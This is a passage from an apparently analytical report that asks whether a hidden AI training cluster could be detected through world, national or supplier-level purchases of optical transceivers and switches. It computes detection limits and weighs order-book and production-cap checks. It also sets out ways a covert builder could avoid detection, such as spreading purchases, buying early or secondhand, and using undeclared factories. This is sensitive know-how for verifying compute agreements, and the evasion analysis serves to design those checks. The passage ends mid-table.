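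Revenue would be a worse denominator than units. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the market for AI transceivers at $16.5 billion in 2025 and $26 billion in 2026. A later TrendForce forecast puts pluggable modules for AI networks at $84.1 billion in 2027, up 76 per cent, according to *TrendForce：預估2027年AI網通與互連產值將達2,798億美元* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. That growth rate implies about $48 billion in 2026 (own arithmetic: 84.1 ÷ 1.76), nearly twice the earlier forecast. TrendForce may have revised its view, widened the category or done both. Dividing a hidden purchase by the earlier figure would make its share of the market look almost twice as large as dividing by the later one.

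### Whether switches are easier to count

A cluster built to NVIDIA's plan needs about a hundredth as many switches as modules, so there are fewer to monitor, but the switch market is larger by revenue. TrendForce expects AI switches to bring in $105 billion in 2027, 聯合新聞網 reports, compared with the $84.1 billion for pluggable modules. The switch figure includes switches that connect accelerators within a rack as well as those in the back-end network.

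The number of modules gives a rough estimate of the number of switches. NVIDIA's three-tier design has 100 modules per switch, and Cisco's has about 53. If all 80 million modules went into networks like these, the networks would need between 0.8 million and 1.5 million switches (own arithmetic). A hidden cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need 3,500 switches with NVIDIA's design, or 0.4 per cent of the 0.8 million, and 11,300 with Cisco's, or 0.75 per cent of the 1.5 million.

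These shares are the same as the cluster's shares of modules because the calculation assumes that everyone builds the same kind of network. The switch market is smaller in units, but the hidden purchase is smaller by the same proportion. Switches would be the better signal only if ordinary data centres bought fewer fast switches per module than training clusters do. An analyst would need a count of high-speed switches or ports, broken down by buyer, to check that.

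One new kind of switch, with co-packaged optics, does have a very small market. These switches need no plug-in transceivers because the parts that turn electrical signals into light sit beside the switching chip. Goldman Sachs expects suppliers to ship 10,000 of them in 2026, 92,000 in 2027 and 131,000 in 2028, according to 卜. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need 3,500 if each had 144 ports. That would be 35 per cent of the shipments expected in 2026, 4 per cent in 2027 and 3 per cent in 2028 (own arithmetic).

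The builder of a hidden cluster has a reason to buy ordinary switches while switches with co-packaged optics are rare. Later, the builder might prefer co-packaged optics because they reduce the number of modules a cluster needs. All the 1.6T modules in NVIDIA's plan plug into switches, so co-packaged optics would remove them and leave only the 800G module at each accelerator. The cluster would then need 100,000 modules instead of 350,000 (own arithmetic). Cignal AI expects the industry to deploy tens of millions of co-packaged ports a year by 2030, so module counts will probably become a less complete record of what data centres buy.

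### A baseline of 80 million modules

The calculations below use a baseline of 80 million modules a year at 400G or faster, which is four times Cignal AI's count for the first quarter of 2026. Its advantages over the full-year forecasts are that it starts from modules suppliers had already shipped, and that it covers the modules in a modern back-end network without including hundreds of millions of slower ones.

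This figure is probably too low for all of 2026, because shipments were still rising. TrendForce forecasts 92 million, although its scope may be wider. Goldman Sachs's figure of 78 million covers only modules of 800G or faster. Adding about 20 million 400G modules, as many as shipped in 2025, would bring the total to nearly 100 million (own arithmetic, again assuming an even split in 2025). At 100 million, every share in the table below would fall by a fifth.

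The table divides the low, middle and high estimates of how many modules a cluster needs by 80 million. The last column shows how long the world's suppliers take to ship the middle estimate. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Accelerators | Low | Middle | High | World shipping time, middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.007% | 16 minutes |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.09% | 2.7 hours |
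| 100,000 | 0.15% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.6 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5% | 4.4% | 9.4% | 16 days |

The middle estimate of the share for 100,000 accelerators is less than half the earlier rough figure of 1%, which assumed a market of 30 million modules.

The cluster accounts for a somewhat larger share of shipments when measured by capacity instead of module count, because its modules are faster than average. If the 80 million modules consist of 10 million at 1.6T, 42 million at 800G and 28 million at 400G, their combined capacity is about 61 million terabits per second. A three-tier network for 100,000 accelerators has 480,000 terabits per second of module capacity, or 0.8 per cent of the total (own arithmetic). This percentage depends on the mix of speeds, which public figures only partly establish.

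Even the narrower baseline includes many modules used outside accelerator networks. At 3.5 modules per accelerator, its 80 million modules would connect about 23 million accelerators (own arithmetic), more than the 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world according to the estimates Koopmanschap and Barten use. Some of the modules must therefore go to storage, ordinary cloud servers, spares or networks with more optics per chip.

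The shares also assume that the owner spreads the purchase over a year. If all 350,000 modules were delivered in one quarter, they would make up about 1.8 per cent of that quarter's shipments (own arithmetic: 350,000 ÷ 20 million). If deliveries were spread over three years, they would make up less than 0.15 per cent of each year's shipments.

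## Testing whether a hidden purchase shows in the world total

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs about 350,000 modules, or 0.4 per cent of a year's world shipments. To see that purchase in the total, an analyst would have to predict everyone else's purchases to within about 0.13 per cent. An error of 5 per cent would be excellent in this market, where recent forecasts have missed by much more. Even then, the smallest cluster the analyst could reliably detect would have nearly 4 million accelerators.

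### Swings in shipments and spending

In the first quarter of 2024, suppliers shipped well over 3 million modules of 400G or faster, according to Converge Digest's *Cignal AI 400 and 800GbE module shipments jump more than 25% QoQ*. Two years later they shipped almost 20 million in a quarter, an average growth of about 25 per cent a quarter (own arithmetic, starting from 3.3 million). An analyst could allow for this growth if it were steady.

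Growth in optical module shipments accelerated sharply between early 2025 and early 2026. The 145 per cent annual growth that Cignal AI reported for early 2026 implies shipments of about 8 million modules in the first quarter of 2025. Shipments passed 10 million in the third quarter, according to Lightwave's *AI-driven datacenter and transport builds drove optical component revenue to almost $25B*. They rose by about 22 per cent over those two quarters, then by nearly 100 per cent over the next two. An analyst who assumed the earlier pace would continue would have predicted about 12 million modules for the first quarter of 2026. That forecast would have been nearly 8 million too low, an error over 20 times the number of modules the hidden cluster needs. Because the published counts are rounded, the true error could be nearer 5 million (own arithmetic throughout).

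Professional forecasters have had similar trouble. In January, Cignal AI's *Optical Component Revenue Reaches Nearly $25B in 2025* (2026) forecast more than 5 million 1.6T modules for 2026. By April, the forecast had risen to almost 10 million in Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026), and by June it was over 10 million. The increase of about 5 million is 20 times the number of 1.6T modules in NVIDIA's plan for 100,000 accelerators (own arithmetic).

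Forecasts are more accurate once most of the year is over. In January 2026, with three quarters of 2025 already counted, Cignal AI expected 42 million modules for the year, and the final count was just over 42 million. The error was probably less than a million, or about 2 per cent. But such a forecast already includes any modules a hidden buyer received in those three quarters, so it is a poor baseline for finding that buyer.

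Another way to predict demand is to look at large cloud buyers' capital spending, the money they put into buildings and equipment. C114通信网 reports that LightCounting has found this spending grows and slows along with sales of Ethernet modules. But capital spending is also hard to predict. The yearly totals below come from *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart by Vanguard, an American investment company. The changes are our own calculations.

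| Year | Capital spending | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | up 21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | down 3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | up 56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | up 73% |
| 2026 (partly estimated) | $777 billion | up 87% |

Financial analysts underestimated these increases. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, their average forecast implied growth of about 20 per cent, but actual growth exceeded 50 per cent in both years (Goldman Sachs, *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026*, 2025). Spending was at least 25 per cent above the forecast each year (own arithmetic, 1.5 ÷ 1.2). In December 2025 the average forecast for 2026 was $527 billion. By October 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone expected to spend $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026), at least 37 per cent more than that forecast (own arithmetic).

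One company's purchases can noticeably change the world total. Amazon's capital spending rose from $54.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $77.3 billion in the third, according to AktienCheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an article on a German investment site. LightCounting estimates that optics account for 3.1 per cent of the top five cloud companies' capital spending, Lightwave reports. If that share applied to Amazon's increase, Amazon spent about $716 million more on optics than in the previous quarter. At the average price of $410, that would be 1.7 million modules, enough for five hidden clusters of 100,000 accelerators (own arithmetic). The estimate is rough because a company may pay for a building months before it buys the optics.

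Even a perfect forecast of capital spending would leave demand for optics too uncertain to reveal a hidden purchase. LightCounting puts optics at 2.7 per cent of capital spending in 2025 and 3.1 per cent in 2026. On spending of $730 billion, an error of just 0.1 percentage points in this share would change the demand estimate by $730 million, or about 1.8 million modules (own arithmetic).

### A forecast that changed by 40 million modules

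卜 reports that in September 2026 Goldman Sachs raised its forecast of 2027 demand for modules of 800G or faster by 39 per cent, to 144 million. The earlier forecast must have been about 104 million, so the revision added about 40 million modules (own arithmetic: 144 − 144 ÷ 1.39). That increase is 115 times the number of modules a cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs, and half of today's yearly shipments of all modules at 400G or faster. The bank also raised its 2028 forecast by 36 per cent, to 171 million, an increase of 45 million.

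The old and new forecasts of 2027 demand differ by 40 million modules, so at least one of them must be wrong by 20 million or more. The revision doesn't measure either forecast's error, because nobody yet knows how many modules buyers will want that year.

Goldman Sachs made the change for ordinary reasons. It expects more racks of AI servers, faster modules, and more optics in places that have had few, such as the links within a tightly connected group of accelerators. The Chinese suppliers it visited also disagreed about the size of the market. Their highest and lowest estimates differ by 70 million modules, enough for 200 hidden clusters of 100,000 accelerators each (own arithmetic).

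Suppliers' opinions are also an awkward baseline because they partly reflect orders already placed. If a hidden buyer placed one of those orders, the forecast rises along with the shipments, and the analyst sees no excess.

Forecasters disagree about revenue as well. C114通信网 reports that LightCounting thinks optical module sales could grow by only 30–40 per cent in 2027, even if cloud companies' capital spending grows by 50 per cent. TrendForce forecasts 76 per cent, though the two firms define the market differently. LightCounting is cautious because it expects buyers to end up with more modules than they need, and such a surplus would matter for the test.

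### Shortages, duplicate orders and stock

When parts are scarce, a company that needs 100,000 modules may order 100,000 from each of two suppliers and plan to cancel the slower order. Orders then total twice the real demand. If both suppliers deliver before the company cancels, the extra modules go into its inventory, and it buys fewer the following year. C114通信网 reports that LightCounting has warned of this practice, says such episodes have never ended well, and compares the mood to 2000–2001, when the dot-com boom ended.

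The comparison with the late-1990s telecoms boom is reasonable on spending. Goldman Sachs calculated that the large cloud companies would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the boom's peak, relative to the size of the economy, and their plans now exceed that. But a correction may be milder this time, because managers told Goldman Sachs that every module goes straight into a data centre, which would leave little spare stock.

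A small change in buyers' stocks can hide a cluster whose modules amount to 1.6 days of world shipments. If buyers together add two days' supply to their stocks, they absorb more modules than the hidden cluster needs, and if they add four weeks' supply, they absorb about 6 million (own arithmetic). When they later run those stocks down, shipments fall by the same amount. A hidden purchase in that year would coincide with a total below the forecast, and the analyst would have no reason to raise an alarm.

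Shortages cause a different problem, because shipments then depend on what factories can make. Sales of Ethernet transceivers doubled in 2024 and could have doubled again in 2025 if laser-chip makers had had more capacity, according to LightCounting in Lightwave's *AI applications to dominate the Ethernet transceivers market between 2026-2030*. If factories sell everything they can produce and a hidden buyer obtains 350,000 modules, other customers get 350,000 fewer and the world total does not change. The test cannot detect that purchase, however good the forecast, unless the extra demand leads a factory to expand.

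The shortage could last for years. In January 2026, LightCounting expected the laser chip shortage to end by the summer, but by August it expected the shortage to last until mid-2027. Lumentum's chief executive has since said that the company's optoelectronic products are sold out through early 2029, and that its supply of some of them will fall 30 per cent short of demand through 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *LITE, COHR, AAOI, POET Rise Overnight*.

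Factory capacity is not a reliable way to predict shipments either, because suppliers misjudge their own plans. In August, Applied Optoelectronics, a Texas manufacturer, said on its results call that it would be able to make over 650,000 modules of 800G and 1.6T a month by the end of 2026 (卜, *美国光模块龙头AAOI电话会*). In November, Applied Optoelectronics (2026) lowered the figure to over 500,000 while it dealt with construction problems and a wait for electrical power. The difference of 150,000 a month would equal the hidden cluster's entire purchase in ten weeks (own arithmetic), and Cignal AI tracks 40 such companies.

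### The smallest purchase the test can find

The formula for the detection limit follows from the reasoning behind the landlord's leak. For transceivers, the noise is the forecast's standard error, which is the typical gap between the forecast and what the market would have bought without a hidden cluster.

If the gaps follow a bell curve, only one in twenty is more than 1.645 standard errors above the forecast. An analyst who accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm can therefore set the alarm at that level. As with the leak, a purchase of just that size triggers the alarm only half the time, so it must be larger by another 1.645 standard errors for the alarm to sound 95 per cent of the time. Statisticians call these multipliers z-values, and the general formula is:

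Detection limit = (z for false alarms + z for missed detections) × standard error

If the chances of a false alarm and of a missed detection are each set at 5 per cent, the detection limit is 3.29 standard errors. The table applies this limit to a baseline of 80 million modules, assuming 3.5 modules per accelerator. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Forecast error | Standard error in modules | Detection limit in modules | Detection limit in accelerators |
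|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 million | 66 million | 19 million |
| 10% | 8 million | 26 million | 7.5 million |
| 5% | 4 million | 13 million | 3.8 million |
| 1.3% | 1.1 million | 3.5 million | 1 million |
| 0.13% | 106,000 | 350,000 | 100,000 |

The top row uses the smallest error consistent with the capital-spending forecasts for 2024 and 2025. With that error, a hidden cluster would need nearly as many accelerators as there are leading AI chips in the world (20.2 million) to show in the world total. For a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, which needs about 25,000 modules, to show, the error would have to be below 0.01 per cent.

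At an error of 5 per cent, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators raises the chance of an alarm in a given year only from 5 per cent to 6 per cent. A cluster of a million accelerators raises it to about 22 per cent (own arithmetic).

If inspectors accept a false alarm one year in five and a 50% chance of catching a violator, the multiplier falls from 3.29 to 0.84. The detection limit is then 3.4 million modules, or about 960,000 accelerators, which is still close to the largest cluster anyone could plausibly hide. The number of accelerators that a given limit represents also depends on the owner's choice of network. At the low estimate of 1.2 modules per accelerator, the 13 million module limit under the 3.29 multiplier corresponds to 11 million accelerators (own arithmetic).

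These figures are probably optimistic, because recent errors have not followed a bell curve centred on the forecast. Analysts underestimated capital spending in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If demand for optics had followed spending, a test designed for a 5 per cent error would have raised a false alarm in all three years, because its alarm level is only 8.2 per cent above the forecast (1.645 × 5 per cent, own arithmetic). The analyst could raise future forecasts to compensate, but the correction that LightCounting fears might arrive just as they do so.

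### Subtracting the optics that known accelerators explain

A more promising baseline uses accelerator shipments. Few companies make accelerators, so an analyst can estimate how many ship, multiply by the number of transceivers each one needs, and subtract the result from world transceiver shipments. The remainder should contain transceivers for ordinary servers, storage and any hidden clusters. This method avoids predicting how fast the AI industry will grow, but it requires an accurate ratio of transceivers to accelerators.

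That ratio varies widely between designs. In February 2026, TrendForce projected that nearly 4 million Google TPUs would ship that year and need over 6 million modules of 800G or faster, or about 1.5 per TPU. NVIDIA's designs use 2.5 to 3.5 per accelerator. Google's network needs fewer because it uses copper for short links and optical circuit switches between racks. These switches use tiny mirrors to send light from one fibre into another, so they need no transceivers of their own.

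If the analyst applied NVIDIA's ratios to 4 million TPUs, they would estimate 10 million to 14 million modules instead of 6 million. They would then subtract 4 million to 8 million too many, enough to hide 11 to 23 clusters of 100,000 accelerators (own arithmetic). Someone who knows Google's design would avoid this mistake, but much smaller ones also matter. "Nearly 4 million" could mean 3.9 million, and "over 6 million" could mean 6.1 million. There would then be 1.56 modules per TPU instead of 1.5, a difference of about 250,000 modules across 4 million TPUs, which is most of what a hidden cluster would need (own arithmetic).

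The ratio of modules to chips also changes between generations. If a tenth of 4 million TPUs belonged to the coming generation, with twelve modules per chip, they would need 4.2 million more modules than TrendForce's ratio implies (own arithmetic: 400,000 × 10.5). An analyst would have to know quite precisely when Google switched designs.

The number of modules that NVIDIA's customers will need is similarly uncertain. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 55,000 racks of AI servers for 2026 implies about 4 million accelerators, assuming 72 in each rack. These would need 10 million modules if their owners all built two-tier networks with NVIDIA's parts, and 24 million if they all built three-tier networks with Cisco's.

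If the analyst narrows all this down to an error of only half a module per accelerator, in the same direction for the TPUs and the racks, the total error across 8 million accelerators is 4 million modules. That equals a 5 per cent error in the world total, so the detection limit is again 13 million modules. To find a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the analyst would need to know the average ratio to within about 0.013 modules per accelerator (own arithmetic: 106,000 ÷ 8 million).

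Even if the analyst knew the exact number of modules per accelerator, most of the modules would remain unexplained. At 1.5 modules per TPU and 3.5 for the accelerators in the racks, the two groups account for 20 million of the 80 million modules. If the analyst can predict the other 60 million to within 5 per cent, the detection limit is about 10 million modules, or 2.8 million accelerators (own arithmetic).

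This part of demand is also changing. Data centres used to need about one general-purpose processor for every ten accelerators, but some now need nearly one per accelerator because AI agents do more work outside the accelerators. Dell'Oro Group, quoted by IEEE ComSoc, expects this to expand the front-end networks that connect ordinary servers. Faster growth in the remainder would therefore most likely reflect this change rather than a hidden cluster.

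If the analyst subtracts the optics for every accelerator sold, this also removes the modules in any cluster of smuggled chips, because those chips appear in their maker's sales figures. The remainder would then include only clusters with unrecorded chips, such as those from a secret domestic factory. The analyst could instead subtract only the optics for accelerators with a known owner, but Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates leave 4.5 million chips without one. At 3.5 modules each, those chips would account for nearly 16 million modules, bought over several years (own arithmetic). Most of these chips presumably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has traced.

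### Longer records, slow buying and early buying

Averaging several years of data helps only if the hidden buyer keeps buying. If errors in different years are independent, the error of the average falls with the square root of the number of years. A state secretly adding 100,000 accelerators every year would have to continue for about 1,400 years before a test with a 5 per cent yearly error could reliably detect it (own arithmetic: (5 ÷ 0.133)²). Even this estimate is optimistic, because the errors in capital-spending forecasts have been in the same direction for three years running, and averaging does not remove such errors.

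Analysts don't have a long record of comparable purchases because buyers move to a new generation of optics before several years of data build up on the old one. Companies that Goldman Sachs visited said product generations in data-centre optics now last one or two years, compared with five in telecoms. Suppliers shipped nearly as many 800G modules in the first quarter of 2024 as in all of 2023, Converge Digest reports, and 1.6T modules have only just begun to ship in volume.

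Counting shipments over shorter periods makes a rushed purchase easier to detect. If all 350,000 modules arrived in one month, they would make up about 5 per cent of that month's shipments. With a 5 per cent monthly error, the detection limit would be about 1.1 million modules, or 310,000 accelerators (own arithmetic). But monthly figures are volatile. *AI server tracker* (Wang, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of six Taiwanese optical suppliers rose 16.4 per cent between August and September 2026. No public source gives monthly figures for world module shipments.

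The hidden buyer can easily avoid such a test by spreading the purchase over, say, three years. Adding the three years together captures the full purchase but also combines three years of errors, which raises the detection limit from 13 million modules to about 23 million, or 6.5 million accelerators (own arithmetic, 13.2 million × √3).

The test cannot detect modules bought before an agreement begins, because they are already part of the baseline and the owner buys nothing afterwards. But an early buyer has to guess which speeds and connectors future accelerators will use, and a wrong guess could mean a slower network or a second purchase.

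Scarcity makes stockpiling harder but not impossible. Applied Optoelectronics' managers said in August that customers wanted 20 to 40 per cent more than the company could supply, and it has since signed a multi-year agreement with a large cloud buyer. A newcomer might have to wait behind such customers, pay more, or buy through one of them. But its order would be modest by industry standards. At an investor conference, a Cisco executive described a hypothetical cloud company asking for capacity to make a million optics a month, according to MarketBeat's *Cisco Systems Sees AI Fueling Optics Growth as Hyperscaler Demand Ramps Up*. At that rate, the hidden cluster's modules would take about eleven days to make (own arithmetic).

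A patient buyer could also wait for demand to fall and buy surplus modules from overstocked companies, or buy used modules from closed data centres. Both would already have been counted as shipments in earlier years, so buying them would add nothing to the total that the analyst is watching.

### When the total would be informative

A hidden purchase would be hard to detect in the world total even if the market stopped growing and became easier to predict. The forecasts that Vanguard compiled show capital spending levelling off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If optics kept their 3.1 per cent share of that spending, a $100 billion change from one year to the next would still shift module purchases by about 7.6 million (own arithmetic). With a forecast error of 2 per cent, an analyst could find the purchases for 100,000 accelerators only if the world bought no more than 5.3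 million modules a year. Suppliers were already shipping at more than twice that rate in early 2024.

An agreement that stopped the construction of large clusters might shrink the market enough for a hidden purchase to show in the world total, since most remaining purchases would be replacements and equipment for ordinary data centres. The total would be hardest to interpret in the first years after the halt, because companies would cancel orders and sell surplus modules. A violator might also have the strongest reason to build in those years.

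A small product category offers the same advantage sooner. About 10,000 switches with co-packaged optics are forecast to ship in 2026. If an analyst could predict that total to within 10 per cent, the smallest detectable hidden purchase would be about 3,300 switches, slightly fewer than a cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs (own arithmetic). The forecast for 2027 is nine times higher, so the opportunity would be brief, and the builder could avoid this test by using ordinary switches.

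A production cap would help more, because inspectors could count modules instead of forecasting demand. Under the cap, every maker would report its output and deliveries, and every declared owner would confirm what it received. A hidden buyer could obtain modules only if a maker exceeded the cap or a delivery had no confirmed recipient. With 80 million modules to account for, the records would have to be accurate to within about 106,000 modules, or one in 750, for inspectors to find a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

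The cap would also have to cover every maker. In November 2026, Applied Optoelectronics had enough equipment to make nearly 330,000 modules a month. An undeclared factory with a tenth of that capacity could supply the whole cluster in about eleven months (own arithmetic).

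## Looking at single countries, suppliers and orders

A purchase of 350,000 modules is too small to detect in a world market of 80 million, but an analyst would almost certainly notice it in a country that normally buys 100,000. Dividing the market into smaller groups lowers the detection limit as long as the percentage error grows more slowly than the group shrinks. This doesn't work for single orders, because cloud companies routinely order as many modules as a hidden cluster would need. An investigator who reads order books therefore has to look for an unexplained buyer or destination.

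### Detection limits for countries

The table applies the earlier limit of 3.29 standard errors to four markets, again with 3.5 modules per accelerator. The sizes of the two smaller markets and all the errors are assumptions, and the limits are this report's own calculations. The figure for China comes from 卜's report that suppliers visited by Goldman Sachs expect Chinese demand to exceed 50 million modules. It is probably a forecast for 2027, when the world total will also be above 80 million.

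| Market | Modules a year | Forecast error | Detection limit in modules | Detection limit in accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 80 million | 5% | 13 million | 3.8 million |
| China | 50 million | 5% | 8.2 million | 2.4 million |
| Medium-sized market | 1 million | 10% | 330,000 | 94,000 |
| Small market | 100,000 | 20% | 66,000 | 19,000 |

The small market is 800 times smaller than the world market, but its relative error is only four times larger, so the detection limit is 200 times lower. In the medium-sized market, the test would detect a cluster of 100,000 accelerators on NVIDIA's three-tier plan about 97 per cent of the time. If the owner used the low-optics design, with 120,000 modules, the chance of detection would drop to about a third (own arithmetic). In China, the country test is hardly better than the world test.

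The forecast error for the medium-sized market may be larger than 10 per cent. If the world consisted of 80 such markets with independent errors of 10 per cent, most of the errors would cancel out, and the world forecast would be wrong by only about 1.1 per cent (own arithmetic: 10 ÷ √80). Actual world forecasts miss by much more, so the errors in different countries must either be larger or move together. The analyst can correct for errors that move together. If a boom lifts purchases 15 per cent above the forecast almost everywhere, they can raise each country's forecast by 15 per cent and look for the country that still stands out.

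A single project can also sharply raise purchases in a small market. A new declared data centre with 30,000 accelerators would need about 105,000 modules, which would double the small market's purchases in one year (own arithmetic). An analyst has to learn about every such project in advance, and with so few projects the errors won't follow a bell curve. But with only a few projects a year, the analyst can check each one.

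Testing many countries produces more false alarms. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 100 countries, about five innocent countries a year would trigger the alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5 per cent, the analyst would have to raise the alarm level from 1.645 to about 3.29 standard errors, which raises the detection limit to 4.94. The smallest detectable cluster would then have about 141,000 accelerators in the medium-sized market and 28,000 in the small one (own arithmetic). The higher alarm level is more worthwhile if each alarm leads to a demand for an inspection, since five of those could wreck an agreement, than if it leads only to a polite request for an explanation.

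A country's import total is only useful if the modules stay there. A factory in Taiwan or Southeast Asia may export the modules it imports inside finished equipment, and a trading company may resell its imports abroad. Import records also miss modules that buyers in China get from domestic makers.

The analyst can narrow the group further by looking at one product within one country. 卜 reports that Chinese buyers have only begun to take 1.6T modules in volume. Suppose they bought 500,000 in a year and the analyst could predict that number to within 20 per cent. The detection limit would then be about 330,000 modules, enough for 130,000 accelerators at NVIDIA's ratio of 2.5 modules per accelerator, compared with 2.4 million accelerators for all Chinese purchases (own arithmetic). This advantage would shrink as 1.6T modules became common, and a builder could again avoid the test by using 800G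 modules.

### How buyers order modules and switches

A large purchase of modules takes months and leaves records along the way. Before a cloud company accepts modules in volume, it normally qualifies them by testing whether they work reliably in its own equipment. Applied Optoelectronics announced one such order on 9 March 2026 (*AOI Receives First Volume Order of 1.6T Data Center Transceivers*, 2026). It expected to start shipping early in the third quarter, once the customer had qualified the product, and to finish in the fourth.

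Orders for 800G modules followed the same pattern on a shorter schedule. Applied Optoelectronics' *AOI Receives New Order for 800G Data Center Transceivers* (2026) announced the first on 23 March, and its *AOI Receives New Upsized Order for 800G Data Center Transceivers* (2026) announced a larger one from the same customer on 2 April. The company planned to deliver the first order between the second and third quarters and the larger one by the end of the year. A government that could read these records would learn of a purchase weeks or months before most of the modules arrived.

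Suppliers probably know their largest customers well. Managers told Goldman Sachs that making modules involves more than assembly, because there are many versions and customers expect research support and quick responses. A buyer would have to explain any unusual requirements to the supplier's engineers, but would have less to explain if it wanted only standard modules.

Because parts are scarce, this process now also includes long-term contracts. Converge Digest describes the first 800G order as part of a wider effort by buyers to secure parts early. Module makers do the same with their own suppliers. 卜 reports that Innolight, the largest maker, invests directly in some suppliers and signs prepayment and long-term supply agreements with them. Another Chinese company, Dongshan Precision (东山精密), has already secured 10 million digital signal processors for 2027. These chips clean up the electrical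 signal in a fast module.

Contracts for signal processors could help an inspectorate check whether a module maker reports all its output. If every module needs one processor, a maker that received 10 million processors and reported 9 million modules would have to account for the other million processors. But the contracts would not identify the final buyer of any module.

Many buyers also buy their modules from a company that did not make them. A builder may order servers, switches and optics together from a system maker, or buy from a reseller. According to Fusion Worldwide, a distributor of electronic parts, NVIDIA does not make its own optics, and Innolight and another Chinese company, Eoptolink, together supply about 60 per cent of its 800G volume. For those modules, Innolight's order book would show NVIDIA as the customer. An investigator would need NVIDIA's records to find the next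 buyer, and perhaps a reseller's records after that.

### Ordinary orders as large as a cluster's

In March, Applied Optoelectronics announced an order for 1.6T modules worth more than $200 million. Goldman Sachs expects these modules to stay above $700 each. At $700 to $1,000 each, the order was for about 200,000 to 285,000 modules (own arithmetic). A cluster of 100,000 accelerators on NVIDIA's three-tier plan needs 250,000 1.6T modules.

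The two 800G orders came to $124 million. At an assumed price of $400 to $600 per module, that would buy 210,000 to 310,000, two to three times as many 800G modules as the same cluster needs (own arithmetic). One mid-sized supplier thus announced orders in less than a month that could have equipped the whole back-end network of a hidden cluster. The customers were large cloud companies buying for ordinary expansion.

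Applied Optoelectronics did not name the buyers of its 800G and 1.6T modules, and outsiders cannot tell whether there were one or two. Converge Digest reports that the same company placed both sets of orders. But Applied Optoelectronics wrote that the $124 million of 800G orders would more than double its backlog from the 800G customer, which would be impossible if that backlog already included a $200 million order for 1.6T modules. Either the backlog figure excludes 1.6T modules or there were two customers.

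A large order is more noticeable at a small supplier. Applied Optoelectronics expected the 1.6T order to lift the customer back above a tenth of its business. At Innolight, $200 million would have been at most 4 per cent of 2025 revenue from data-centre optics (own arithmetic). An unknown buyer placing such an order with a small company would attract attention from managers, and probably from shareholders too, but at the largest makers the order might not stand out.

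An investigator with the order book could learn more from who the buyer is and where the equipment is going than from the size of the order. An order for 30,000 modules from a company with no known data centre business deserves more attention than one for 300,000 from Microsoft. The investigator could check whether the buyer owns a declared data centre, whether the delivery address has a building with enough electrical power for the equipment, and whether the accelerator makers have a record of selling chips to the same company.

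### Switch orders as evidence

Switches are no more useful relative to modules in a statistical test of one country than in one of the world total, but investigators can follow up individual switch orders more easily. They would have to account for 3,500 switches instead of 350,000 modules, and each switch is large, expensive and likely to be listed in the buyer's inventory. At one switch per 100 modules, as in NVIDIA's three-tier design, the medium-sized market in the table would buy about 10,000 switches a year (own arithmetic). A small team could plausibly trace them all, while tracing a million modules would take far more people.

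A switch order can also show the size of the network. A buyer who orders 216 of the switches in NVIDIA's plan may be building a two-tier cluster of about 10,000 accelerators. A company without a declared cluster would struggle to explain an order for thousands of InfiniBand switches, which are made for large computers. It could more easily explain Ethernet switches, because every data centre uses them, though the Cisco and OpenAI designs show that they are also good enough for training.

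As with modules, a declared cluster can generate an order as large as the hidden one's. The 75,000-accelerator training job that Araujo and colleagues report would have needed about 3,500 switches at their design's rate of 4,700 per 100,000 accelerators (own arithmetic). Some switches also come from outside the few famous brands. SemiAnalysis' *AI Networking Model*, a commercial database, separates branded switches from "white-box" ones, which manufacturers sell without a brand and buyers run with software of their choice. It lists 11 switch vendors and 13 optics vendors. Investigators would therefore need records from nearly as many companies for switches as for modules, though they would have far fewer switches to trace.

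### Explaining the orders of known buyers

SemiAnalysis's model is the closest public example of a baseline built customer by customer. It covers 2023 to 2026 and includes more than 80 arrangements that Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, xAI and smaller cloud companies use to network each type of accelerator. For each arrangement, SemiAnalysis multiplies the number of switches, modules and cables per accelerator by the number of accelerators the company has deployed. It then compares the sum with separate estimates of the whole market.

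This avoids wrongly applying NVIDIA's module ratio to Google's TPUs. It could also show that a company had bought more optics than its known accelerators need. But the model only estimates each buyer's expected purchases, so an investigator would still need order books to learn the actual ones.

Comparing the model with the whole market could hide the purchase an analyst is looking for. When the sum for known buyers falls short of the market total, the modeller has to decide whether there is an unknown buyer or the assumptions are wrong. A modeller who sells forecasts to investors will usually adjust the assumptions, since a ratio that is slightly too low is much more likely than a secret cluster. That adjustment would add a hidden purchase to the estimate for a known buyer such as Google or Meta. To use the model for verification, an analyst would have to set the ratios from network plans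 and inspections before looking at the total.

Even a very good model of module purchases could miss a large cluster. If the four largest cloud companies put 3.1 per cent of their capital spending into modules, which is LightCounting's figure, and pay an average of $410 each, they will buy about 55 million in 2026. A 1 per cent error in that total would put the detection limit at 1.8 million modules, or about 520,000 accelerators (own arithmetic).

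A government that has the suppliers' order books can subtract the large companies' actual orders instead of an estimate, which leaves about 25 million modules. This figure is very rough, since suppliers expect China alone to buy twice as many. A statistical test on the remainder would still be weak, because with a 5 per cent error the detection limit would be 4.1 million modules, or 1.2 million accelerators (own arithmetic).

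Investigators would do better to review the remaining buyers individually. If they reviewed everyone who bought at least 10,000 modules in a year, they would have at most 2,500 buyers to consider, since 2,500 buyers with 10,000 modules each would account for all 25 million. The table shows the trade-off for three thresholds. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Modules a year that trigger a review | Most buyers to review | Smallest cluster reviewed, NVIDIA's plan | Smallest cluster reviewed, low-optics design |
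|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 250 | 29,000 accelerators | 83,000 accelerators |
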